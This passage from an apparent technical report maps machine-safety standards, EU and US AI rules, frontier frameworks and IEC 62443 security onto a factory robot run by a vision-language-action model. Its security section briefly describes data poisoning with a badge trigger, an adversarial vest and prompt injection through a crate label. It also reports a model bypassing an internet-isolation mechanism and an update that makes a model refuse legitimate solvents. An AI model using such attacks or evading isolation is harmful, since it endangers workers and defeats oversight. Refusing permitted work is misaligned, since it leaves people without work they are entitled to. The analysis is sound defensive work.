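A reckless model will get into more situations that the scanner handles badly, even if the monitor was designed for constant use. A manufacturer could fairly argue that this design limits the effect on random hardware faults, since a relay doesn't wear out much faster when the model is reckless (although brakes might).

The model can also invalidate the assumptions behind the monitor. The calculation above assumed a certain braking rate. If the model has the robot pick up a much heavier part, and the brakes can then slow the robot only half as quickly, the necessary distance rises from about 2.4 to 4.1 metres, and the monitor would allow full speed at distances that are no longer safe. Engineers can solve this by weighing the load or by assuming the heaviest one, but they have to know that the model might select such a heavy part.

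These details matter most if the vision-language-action model belongs to class III, because the scheme then offers no accepted route at level C. The manufacturer would have to reach level D by showing that segregating the model and controlling its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. That will be difficult for a model that decides where a robot drives and what it carries. Alternatively, the manufacturer could narrow the model's job, for instance to a fixed list of parts and routes, and argue that it now belongs to class II.

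ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), a technical report on machine learning and ISO 12100, makes a similar distinction. It explains how to include the hazards of machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but only for AI that acts within specific limits. A monitor works well for enforcing limits on speed and distance, but it doesn't limit what the robot hands to someone.

### Harm at a safe speed

Suppose a worker asks the robot for a can of degreaser and the vision-language-action model picks up a similar can of concentrated acid. The arm moves slowly and with low force, and it stops at the correct distance from the worker. Every value the monitor checks is within limits, so the monitor lets the robot hand over the acid.

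Perlo and colleagues give a milder example, in which a humanoid fails to predict that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table and break. They also describe a group of robots that get stuck in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves. A good monitor should prevent that accident, because it is still a collision. The danger from the glass and the acid depends on what the objects are, which a laser scanner doesn't measure. Researchers use the term semantic safety for avoiding dangers of this kind.

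Conventional engineering can deal with some of these hazards. The robot could scan the barcode on every can and release only cans that match the order, or the factory could keep acids out of the storeroom the robot visits. Both measures are easy to check, and the second follows ISO 12100's preference for removing a hazard by design. But each measure covers only a hazard that somebody has already thought of. A worker could also ask the robot to put a wet cloth on a heater or stack boxes in front of a fire exit.

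The manufacturer may therefore want to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and rely on those refusals for safety. If the risk assessment relies on them to make the risk acceptable, the model is performing a safety function for that hazard. Even with a speed monitor, the model is then at level A1 again, where there is no accepted route for class III technology.

Researchers have begun to test robot models on hazards of this kind. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet and colleagues, is the work behind Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, and Perlo and colleagues cite it as an example of building safety guardrails for robots from real-world data. Benchmarks like this can show which of two models is more likely to recognise a hazard, but converting a score into something like a performance level (PL) requires an estimate of how often the hazard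 occurs.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of dangerous requests and the example robot gets one such request a week. The robot will carry out a dangerous request about once every two years, and a fleet of 100 robots will do so about once a week. Each robot's failure rate is 0.00006 per hour, which falls within the range for PL a, the lowest grade. To get below the limit for PL d, the model could miss no more than one in about 6,000 dangerous requests, so it would have to recognise more than 99.98% of them.

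Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 18,000 test requests without a mistake. That is far more practical than 3 million hours of driving, because a computer can run the requests overnight. But the result would apply to the factory only if the test requests resembled what its workers ask for, and a benchmark of household accidents may contain very little about acids and degreasers.

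## Human oversight of a machine, an AI system and a frontier model

If a model's training doesn't stop it from handing over acid, a person may have to step in. People use "oversight" for at least three ways of doing this. A worker presses a red button to stop a robot that is moving towards somebody. A supervisor notices that the robot keeps choosing the wrong can and stops relying on its choices. A model developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and may never see a robot. A mapping with a single row for "human oversight" would hide these differences.

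### Stopping the machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Stop category | What the control system does | On the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The brakes clamp, and the load may slide off |
| 1 | Slows the machine under control, then cuts the power | The robot slows smoothly, then its brakes lock |
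| 2 | Slows the machine under control and leaves the power on | The robot waits for someone to pass, then drives on |

(These have nothing to do with the categories in ISO 13849-1.)

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A person triggers and resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the robot's motion. A protective stop usually triggers automatically and can be any of the three categories. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so the control system has to keep checking that the robot is not moving.

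A protective stop works without anyone watching, so it isn't human oversight in the usual sense. An emergency stop is, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button. If the only person nearby faints, the robot keeps moving. An enabling device, the switch that people hold half pressed near a moving arm, has the opposite default, so the arm stops if the person holding it faints.

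None of these devices requires any knowledge of AI. Even a visitor who has never seen the robot can press the emergency stop, which should be designed for anyone to use.

### The supervisor of a mobile robot

The EU's Machinery Regulation adds a human role for machines that drive themselves. In the consolidated text from the European Union (2026), "autonomous mobile machinery" is mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. The example robot seems to fit. Such machinery must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function, which lets a person check on it from a distance. The regulation sets these conditions:

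- The supervisor can stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but can't do anything else with it remotely.
- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of what the robot is doing, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation is present or impending.
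- If the supervisory function is not active, the robot cannot operate.

Read literally, the second condition also blocks the stop command when the supervisor loses video, which is when many supervisors would most want to stop the robot. The drafters were probably thinking of commands to start and move the robot. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by treating lost video as an inactive supervisory function, so that the robot stops automatically.

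The regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor may look away while the function is active. The robot has to be safe during that time, so its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. If the supervisor sends the robot to its parking bay while somebody is standing in the way, the robot still has to stop.

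A supervisor who steers the robot around a pallet with a joystick arguably becomes a driver instead, because the regulation's definition of "driver" includes a person who guides a machine by remote control. Remote-controlled machinery has its own requirements, such as stopping automatically if the driver loses control or if a validation signal does not arrive in time.

The regulation's general section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, applies to the robot's arm but not to its travelling function. A mapping row that cites the section for the whole robot is therefore only partly right, although a sensible manufacturer would fit a button that stops everything. The robot's driving must meet separate requirements, including safe braking at every load, speed and slope that the manufacturer allows. The robot must also either stay in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals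 and other obstacles nearby, and one that shares the aisles with people needs the detection.

### Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, EU lawmakers moved machinery to a separate list because applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might lead to overlaps. Perlo and colleagues had complained about such overlaps a year earlier. The European Commission will instead add the AI Act's safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, according to a UK government memorandum published by the Northern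 Ireland Assembly.

Article 14 is still worth mapping, since the Commission's version will presumably resemble it. It can also apply directly to the same robot, because AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance are on a separate list of high-risk uses. If the factory starts using the robot's camera to measure how quickly people unload parts, the exemption for machinery does not cover that use. And if the manufacturer never intended the camera for that purpose, the factory could become the "provider" and take on the provider's duties.

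The article requires designers to make effective oversight possible while the system is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The customer, whom the Act calls the "deployer", has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must enable those people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

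- Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The supervisor should know that the camera model struggles with people in dark overalls.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Suppose the robot reports "Blocked by a pallet. Drive around?" and the supervisor has pressed "yes" 300 times without a problem. The supervisor may press it again when the "pallet" is a kneeling electrician.
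- Interpret its output correctly. For a vision-language-action model the output is movement, so a display of the robot's intended path and the object it intends to pick up would help.
- Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

Version 1.0 of the NIST framework covers much of the same material, but its outcomes concern what an organisation does, whereas Article 14 is mainly about how the system has to work. Under Map 3.5, for instance, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. A company could do this well even if its robot's screen shows nothing useful.

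### Which elements match

| Article 14 element | Closest counterpart on the machine | Closest outcomes in the NIST framework | Does the machine counterpart meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | Handbook; supervisor's view and alerts | Map 2.2 (knowledge limits), Map 3.4 (operators' proficiency) | Partly |
| Automation bias | None | No dedicated outcome; Govern 3.2 (oversight roles) is the nearest | No |
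| Interpret output | Supervisor's view and alerts | Measure 2.9 (explaining the model and interpreting its output) | Partly |
| Disregard, override or reverse | Remote stop; move to a safe position | Manage 4.1 (monitoring plans, including override) | Partly |
| Stop in a safe state | Emergency stop; remote stop | Manage 2.4 (disengaging and deactivating) | Yes, if stopping leaves the robot safe |

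The emergency stop meets the last element, with a condition that matters for robots that can fall over. It does not reduce automation bias and may make it worse, because a supervisor who knows there is a button may feel less need to question the robot. The manufacturer could add training, make the supervisor look at the camera picture before answering, or occasionally insert a test case. Neither the robot standards nor the requirements for the supervisory function include any of these measures.

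The supervisory function concerns the machine's position and surroundings, so it matches understanding and interpretation less closely than it appears to. A supervisor could clearly see the robot approaching a worker at a safe speed and still not know that the can in its gripper contains acid. The handbook has a similar weakness, because ISO 10218 has no heading for the conditions in which a model performs badly.

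The two sets of rules can conflict over whether a supervisor may override the model. Suppose the camera model mistakes a life-sized poster of a worker on the factory wall for a person and repeatedly stops the robot. The error is obvious, and under Article 14 the supervisor should be able to disregard the model's output. But if the camera model carries out the safety function, the Machinery Regulation requires the control system to keep performing that function regardless of the supervisor's orders.

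The manufacturer can satisfy both by letting people overrule the AI only in the cautious direction. The supervisor may refuse the robot's choice of can, or take the robot out of use and have somebody take down the poster, but may not order it to drive through a protective stop. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 seems to allow this. It would help if the Commission made this explicit in the delegated acts, because a designer who reads "override" as permission for a bypass switch could get somebody hurt.

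### Oversight of a frontier model

A developer's frontier AI framework concerns the model wherever it runs, whether in a chatbot, a programming tool or a robot. Most frameworks work roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses some kinds of severe harm and sets capability thresholds for each. One threshold might be the ability to help somebody with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
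2. It tests the model before release, and often during development, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Developers call these tests evaluations.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards set for it. Some of these make it harder to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that somebody needs in order to run a copy. Others make it harder to misuse the model, for example by blocking dangerous answers.
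4. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer delays the release or restricts access.
5. After release, it monitors the model and investigates incidents.

The evaluations don't always give a clear answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping with weapons. A machine safety engineer would recognise the practice of assuming the worse case when the evidence is incomplete.

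The severity of the harm is much less familiar. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but not robots. A model could cause a crushed foot in every factory that uses it and stay far below this threshold, although under ISO 12100 the robot's designer would have to address the hazard before any accident happened.

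The three levels differ in almost every respect:

| | Machine | AI system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees it | Nearby workers and the supervisor | People the factory assigns | The developer's staff, auditors and board |
| What they watch | Movement and people nearby | Outputs, errors and limitations | Capabilities, misuse and attempts to evade control |
| How quickly they can act | Seconds | Seconds to days | Hours to months |
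| What they can do | Stop, start or park one robot | Ignore, reverse or stop the system's decisions | Delay a release, add safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Harm that concerns them | One injury | Injury or interference with rights | Dozens to thousands of deaths |

Perlo and colleagues also think that safe embodied AI needs mechanisms at the model, application and organisational layers. They focus their recommendations on applications and organisations. A robot manufacturer has to do much the same, because it usually has little influence over how a frontier developer tests its models.

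### What the frontier rules require for robots

The European Commission published the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. For these models, signatories have to write a framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

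Robots are not among these four, but an appendix to the code lists "capabilities to control physical systems" among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for further risks. That is probably the code's closest link to robots. Another link is its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If a covered model is involved in somebody's death, the developer must make an initial report within 10 days, even if the death happened in a factory.

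California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

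The law's reporting rules can apply to a much smaller accident. A developer has to notify the state within 15 days if loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, which could in principle include a broken foot. But if the robot hands over acid because the model misread a label, it isn't clear that this mistake counts as loss of control.

SB 53 is also unusual in requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks, but it doesn't name any standards. A developer could discuss ISO/IEC 42001 and never mention ISO 10218, which would be reasonable for a chatbot company but wouldn't help a robot manufacturer much.

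The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Mascellino (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks.

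Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House accord. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they already had several of the accord's practices in place and that existing controls have sometimes failed. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. The accord has no equivalent of a performance level (PL) for such a mechanism.

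The signatories have since agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

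None of the risks named in these accounts is specific to robots. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the closest match, an aim "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would cover a model that took over a factory's robots without permission, but not ordinary mistakes by the example robot's model, which has permission to move the robot.

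| Document | Status | Closest link to robots | Use of standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but can show compliance with the AI Act | Control of physical systems as a capability to consider | Fills in until a harmonised standard exists |
| SB 53 | Law in California | Injury from loss of control of a model | Developers describe how they incorporate standards |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Unexpected access to technical systems | Signatories meet to establish standards and best practices |

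Many robots will fall outside all three. A small company that trains a vision-language-action model for factory work probably uses far less computing power than either threshold and earns far less than $500 million. A manufacturer could instead build on a large developer's model, such as Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, which Perlo and colleagues mention as an example of recent progress. Google has a frontier framework and signed the accord, but the manufacturer would still have to ask which of Google's tests involved a robot.

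### A humanoid that falls when it loses power

A category 0 stop can make a humanoid fall. If one 1.7 metres tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A person who pressed the stop button could therefore cause serious injury to someone else standing where the robot fell.

A category 2 stop would let the humanoid keep its balance, but an emergency stop cannot be category 2. That leaves category 1, in which the humanoid crouches or kneels under power and then switches off. This also fits Article 14, which requires a halt in a safe state, and the supervisory function, which allows the supervisor to move a machine to a safe position. Someone who maps one stop button requirement to another without checking the stop category could miss the problem.

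A humanoid that kneels in an emergency stop has to keep its balance until it is down, which takes perhaps two seconds. If a trained model controls its balance, the emergency stop depends on that model. The model would then be at usage level A1 in the scheme from TR 5469 (the ISO and IEC report on AI in safety functions), where it needs the strongest evidence. The stop would also be least dependable when the humanoid is moving strangely and people most need to stop it, because a failed balance model may be causing the movement.

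Designers can reduce this dependence with a simpler backup controller that can only make the robot kneel, or with a body that folds gently when it loses power. The standard for balancing robots is still a draft, so manufacturers have to justify their own solution.

Withdrawing the frontier model can cause the same accident. Suppose the humanoid's vision-language-action model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer withdraws it after discovering serious misuse, as frontier frameworks are meant to make possible. If the humanoid is carrying a box on a staircase at that moment, it needs to be able to put the box down and come to rest without the model. The frontier frameworks have no reason to cover this, so the robot manufacturer has to treat the sudden loss of the model as a foreseeable fault.

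### One supervisor for fifty robots

The Machinery Regulation sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. Whether one person can supervise many robots depends mostly on how often they raise alerts and how long each alert takes to resolve. If each of 50 robots raises an alert every half hour and each alert takes a minute to resolve, the supervisor has 100 minutes of work every hour. If each robot raises one every two hours, the work falls to a manageable 25 minutes an hour, but roughly 40% of alerts would arrive while the supervisor was already dealing with another.

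Even a ten-second delay is too long for a supervisor to prevent a collision, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time. The regulation deals with this well, because it requires the robot to perform its own safety functions and leaves the supervisor to handle only the rest. The remote controls must also clearly identify the robot being controlled, so that the supervisor doesn't stop robot 17 when robot 71 is the one blocking a fire exit.

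Automation bias is harder to deal with. At 25 alerts an hour, the supervisor answers 200 in an eight-hour shift. If one alert in 1,000 is dangerous, the supervisor sees a dangerous one about once a week. A training course on automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The manufacturer would do better to reduce the number of harmless alerts, or to measure how often supervisors catch a planted error.

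Supervision is also weakest for hazards that no monitor covers. The scanner will stop a robot that gets too close to somebody, even if the supervisor is not paying attention. Nobody will stop the robot with the acid unless it raises an alert, which it would do only if the model's output about the can was uncertain. One person watching 50 video feeds probably would not notice the label on a can, so a manufacturer that counts the supervisor as protection against such mistakes should show that the supervisor is alerted to them in time.

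### One update for the whole fleet

Suppose an update causes the camera model to miss one person in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. A robot that encounters 20 people an hour would then miss someone about once every 50 hours, and a fleet of 100 such robots would miss about two people an hour.

If the 100 robots are spread over 20 factories, each factory has about one miss every ten hours. Most misses won't seem serious, because the worker just steps aside. Only somebody who sees data from the whole fleet is likely to notice the pattern. If that takes a day, the fleet will have missed 48 people, compared with about five under the old version. The misses matter most if the robots have no scanner and monitor.

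Neither an emergency stop nor the supervisory function can withdraw a faulty model from the fleet, because the supervisory function covers only the robots that a particular supervisor can see. Manage 2.4 covers withdrawal. For high-risk systems, Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that finds its system non-compliant to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but that article no longer applies directly to machinery.

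Stopping the whole fleet at once would create other hazards, because the robots would halt wherever they happened to be, some of them in front of fire exits. It would usually be safer to have them finish their current movement, park and return to the previous version of the model. A manufacturer needs to plan and test this procedure before the first bad update, and decide who may order it outside working hours.

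The model developer may also initiate the update. If it adds a safeguard against helping with chemical weapons, the new version might refuse to fetch some legitimate industrial solvents. The model would have improved by the standards of the developer's frontier framework, but the factory's robot would stop mid-job for no apparent reason, and workers may start carrying the solvents themselves.

### Duties that nobody clearly has

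A model developer and a robot manufacturer can each follow their own rules and leave several jobs undone.

Testing an AI model and a robot separately can miss failures that occur when the model controls the robot. The model's developer tests whether it can help with things like weapons and cyberattacks, usually without knowing which robots will use it. The robot's manufacturer tests stopping distance and contact forces. Perlo and colleagues describe a failure that both sets of tests can miss, in which a vision-language-action model misidentifies an object in front of it and then produces a plausible but unsafe plan. Whether this happens often enough to matter depends on the model, the camera, the gripper and what the factory keeps on its shelves. ISO 12100 makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing the resulting risk of injury, but the manufacturer may know very little about the model.

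The AI Act entitles manufacturers to only some of the information they need. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on a model about its acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, interaction with hardware, and training data. This duty concerns the model, so it probably still applies when the model is used in a robot. The required information, listed in Annex XII, does not include error rates or known failure modes. A robot model that outputs only movements may not even count as general-purpose, because that status depends mainly on the ability to generate language, images or video under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

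Article 25 would have filled much of this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. But it no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, so a manufacturer can't rely on such a requirement unless the Commission includes one in its delegated acts.

Reports of accidents may not reach the people who need them. The factory will tell the manufacturer that a robot injured somebody. The manufacturer may conclude that the model chose the wrong object, but neither the robot standards nor the supervisory function requires it to tell the model's developer. The developer can't report an incident it has never heard of, and it may supply the same model to ten other manufacturers. The developer may also discover a weakness in a chatbot and not think to tell the robot manufacturers.

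A contract can cover most of this. The manufacturer could ask for the model's known failure modes, notice before any change, the right to keep using an old version for a while, and a contact available at night. In return, it could promise to report accidents to which the model may have contributed. Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary template terms for such contracts, which a robot manufacturer could use.

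A large manufacturer may get such terms, but a small one that buys model access under a standard contract probably won't. Without them, it should design the robot on the assumption that the model could change or disappear without warning.

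## Security and software updates in industrial control systems

An attacker can also change a robot's model. The failure rate behind a performance level (PL) covers parts that break at random. Two redundant channels rarely break at the same time, but an attacker can disable both at once. In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide to the IEC 62443 standards from the industry alliance ISAGCA, lists this attack among a dozen.

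IEC 62443 is the main security series for industrial automation. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Part 3-3, which contains the requirements for whole systems, dates from 2013, long before factories used vision-language-action models. IEC (2025) notes that the drafting committee is revising parts of the series for emerging technologies, such as internet-connected industrial devices.

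### Zones, conduits and security levels

A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. Dividing a system this way limits how far an intruder can get. According to ISAGCA, the series requires or recommends separating business systems from control systems, and giving separate treatment to safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and anything connected through an external network.

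The example robot is wireless, contains safety equipment and receives updates from outside, so the team has to divide it into zones. The laser scanner, monitor and brakes could form one zone, and the computer that runs the two models could form another. The conduit between them would carry only speed commands. An intruder who took over the models could then make the robot drive badly but couldn't switch off the monitor.

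Each zone and conduit gets a target security level (SL), which depends on the attacker it has to withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Nobody in particular; casual or accidental misuse | A technician connects the wrong laptop |
| SL 2 | Deliberate, with simple means and general skills | A former employee tries an old password |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated, with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | A criminal gang studies the robot's controller |
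| SL 4 | As SL 3, with large resources and strong motivation | A foreign intelligence service |

Security levels (SLs) are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels (SILs), which also run from 1 to 4. A SIL corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures, but an SL doesn't, because nobody can say how often attackers will strike. A controller could have SIL 3 and only SL 1, so a mapping should never convert one into the other.

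IEC explains that a security level is a list of seven numbers, one for each "foundational requirement": identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. In one of its examples, (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), the low fourth number means that confidentiality matters little. That may suit a zone whose only data are motor speeds, but a team that copied it for the robot's computer would leave the model's weights poorly protected.

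### Maker, integrator and owner

The series divides the work among three roles:

- The product supplier develops components securely (Part 4-1) and gives them the necessary security functions (Part 4-2). For the example robot, this is the manufacturer.
- The integrator, a type of service provider, installs the robots and connects them to the factory's network (Part 2-4).
- The asset owner, here the factory, runs a security programme (Part 2-1). It also assesses the risks, divides the system into zones and sets the target levels, as ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* describes.

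The factory owner is ultimately accountable for secure operation but depends on the supplier and service provider for most of the technical work. Trained models increase this dependence, because the owner can check who has passwords to the robot but has no practical way of checking who had access to the training images. The developer of the vision-language-action model fits the supplier role if it delivers the model as a file. If it runs the model on its own servers, it is closer to a service provider, and the contract should specify which requirements it must meet.

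### Attacks on a trained model

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, defines two of the attacks relevant to industrial control systems. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model during training to manipulate its results. In model stealing, an attacker sends a deployed model many queries and uses the answers to train a substitute. An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail, and prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model is only supposed to read.

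| Attack | On the example robot | Closest requirements in IEC 62443 | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False update | Someone installs an altered model | Authentication, system integrity | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Training images show people with a certain badge, labelled "empty aisle" | Secure development, system integrity | Partial |
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or queries the model thousands of times | Data confidentiality, control of use | Partial |
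| Adversarial input | A patterned vest makes the camera model miss its wearer | Validation of inputs | Almost none |
| Prompt injection | A label on a crate reads "Take this to the loading bay" | Control of use, validation of inputs | Almost none |

The two partial rows have the same weakness. IEC 62443 can keep intruders away from the files, but a poisoned image may arrive from a customer's robot through a legitimate channel, and a thief may be a paying customer. Ordinary testing may also miss the poisoning, because the model behaves normally until somebody wears the badge. According to the survey, poisoning matters most when a model is continuously updated with new data, and a manufacturer that retrains on its customers' images is fairly close to that case.

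For the last two rows, the attacker doesn't need network access. Conventional input validation accepts the image of the vest because it is valid. The detector's miss rate of one in 10,000 describes people who turn up by chance, but for somebody wearing the right pattern the rate could be close to 100%.

Machine safety protects better against the vest than the security series does. A laser scanner measures distance, so the pattern doesn't affect it, and a robot with a scanner and monitor would still stop. The manufacturer could arguably record this as what IEC calls a compensating countermeasure, which lets a system reach a security level when a component can't meet a requirement directly. The scanner wouldn't help with the crate, because the robot could carry it to the loading bay at a safe speed.

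IEC 62443 seems to provide a foundation for securing AI in industrial automation, but the ISAGCA is too generous in calling that foundation comprehensive. In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, Thermos (2026) makes the more limited argument that data pipelines, model stores and update paths belong in the security architecture once they influence operations, but that AI still needs separate validation. He writes for a company that tests security, so he has an interest in more testing. His main point still holds, because a system can pass every security check and give unsafe advice based on stale data.

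### Guidance that joins the two fields

Three government projects try to connect AI with industrial security or with cybersecurity in general, and only one has produced a finished document. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the finished one, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is voluntary and written for operators of critical infrastructure, though a parts factory could use most of it.

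The document's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether operational technology needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Unusually for a document on AI, it always uses "safety" on its own to mean functional safety, so safety engineers can read the word as they normally would.

CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. TR 5469 likewise has no accepted route for using a class III model in a safety function. CISA also places language models mostly in the business networks at the top of a plant's hierarchy, with smaller predictive models nearer the equipment. The example robot does not fit this pattern, because its vision-language-action model commands the motors.

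CISA recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This is hard to do with a robot because nobody can approve its movements several times a second. However, the guidance allows safety thresholds and other sensors to serve as points where a person can intervene, and the monitor could supply those.

The advice on suppliers is more directly useful. Operators should ask suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A robot manufacturer may otherwise never get this information from a model developer. Operators should also establish when they can disable AI features, and set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. CISA acknowledges that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT.

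NIST's critical infrastructure profile is at a much earlier stage. A profile applies a general framework to one setting, in this case the NIST AI framework to infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note of 7 April, list the requirements that the profile should address, including these:

- Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output.
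- Graceful degradation means losing performance in stages. If the camera fails, the robot could continue slowly with only its scanner.
- Fail-safe operation means that a failure leaves the system in a safe state.

Determinism is much more useful in the monitor than in the trained model. The manufacturer can remove deliberate randomness from the vision-language-action model so that identical images produce identical movements, but the camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, and a slightly different shadow might change the movement. Sheh and Stanley seem to have something like a deterministic monitor in mind, since their example of a trustworthy robot has redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers".

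On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites people to join a mailing list and comment, but it does not seem to have published a draft of the profile since. NIST is also revising the framework that the profile applies and has released a draft successor.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Its tables give each cybersecurity outcome a priority in each area.

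Those priorities are unsettled. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from a meeting on 28 April, presents four options, from keeping the three levels to dropping priorities altogether. In the sample row on identities and credentials, the outcome for securing AI has priority 1 under one option and "minimal" under another that rates how far AI changes ordinary practice. A team that copies the priorities into a mapping now will probably have to revise it later. NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026 but had not done so by the April meeting.

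Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. The state of NIST's two profiles supports their argument.

### A fixed configuration and a changing model

Machine safety certification applies to the specific hardware, software and settings with which the engineer validated the robot. Anyone who changes them has to check whether the result still holds. AI frameworks are written on the assumption that models get worse as conditions change, so they call for monitoring and, where necessary, retraining. Security engineers also have reason to change software, because attackers can exploit unpatched weaknesses.

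The conflict is greatest when the safety case relies on operating history. Each new model restarts the count of operating hours, so a fleet of 100 robots that gets a new model every month would reach only 2.4% of the 3 million hours that PL d requires.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This helps because a patch to the robot's wireless software can go out within days while a new version of its camera model waits for testing. But the two can't be separated when the weakness is in the model itself. If the camera model fails on a person wearing a patterned vest, the security fix is a retrained model, which may behave differently towards everyone else.

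Part 2-3 of IEC 62443, a technical report on patches, includes a format for exchanging information about them. IEC notes that the format may also suit non-security updates. A factory could use it to learn that a new camera model exists and whether the robot can run it, but would still need the test results.

### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation is the closest thing in European machinery law to a general security requirement. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

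This fills part of a gap in ISO 10218, which provides only for checksums, while AI frameworks call for logs. Section 1.2.1 of the same annex also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, covering five years from each upload. With that log, investigators could find out which version was running when a robot hit somebody, but not necessarily what its camera detected.

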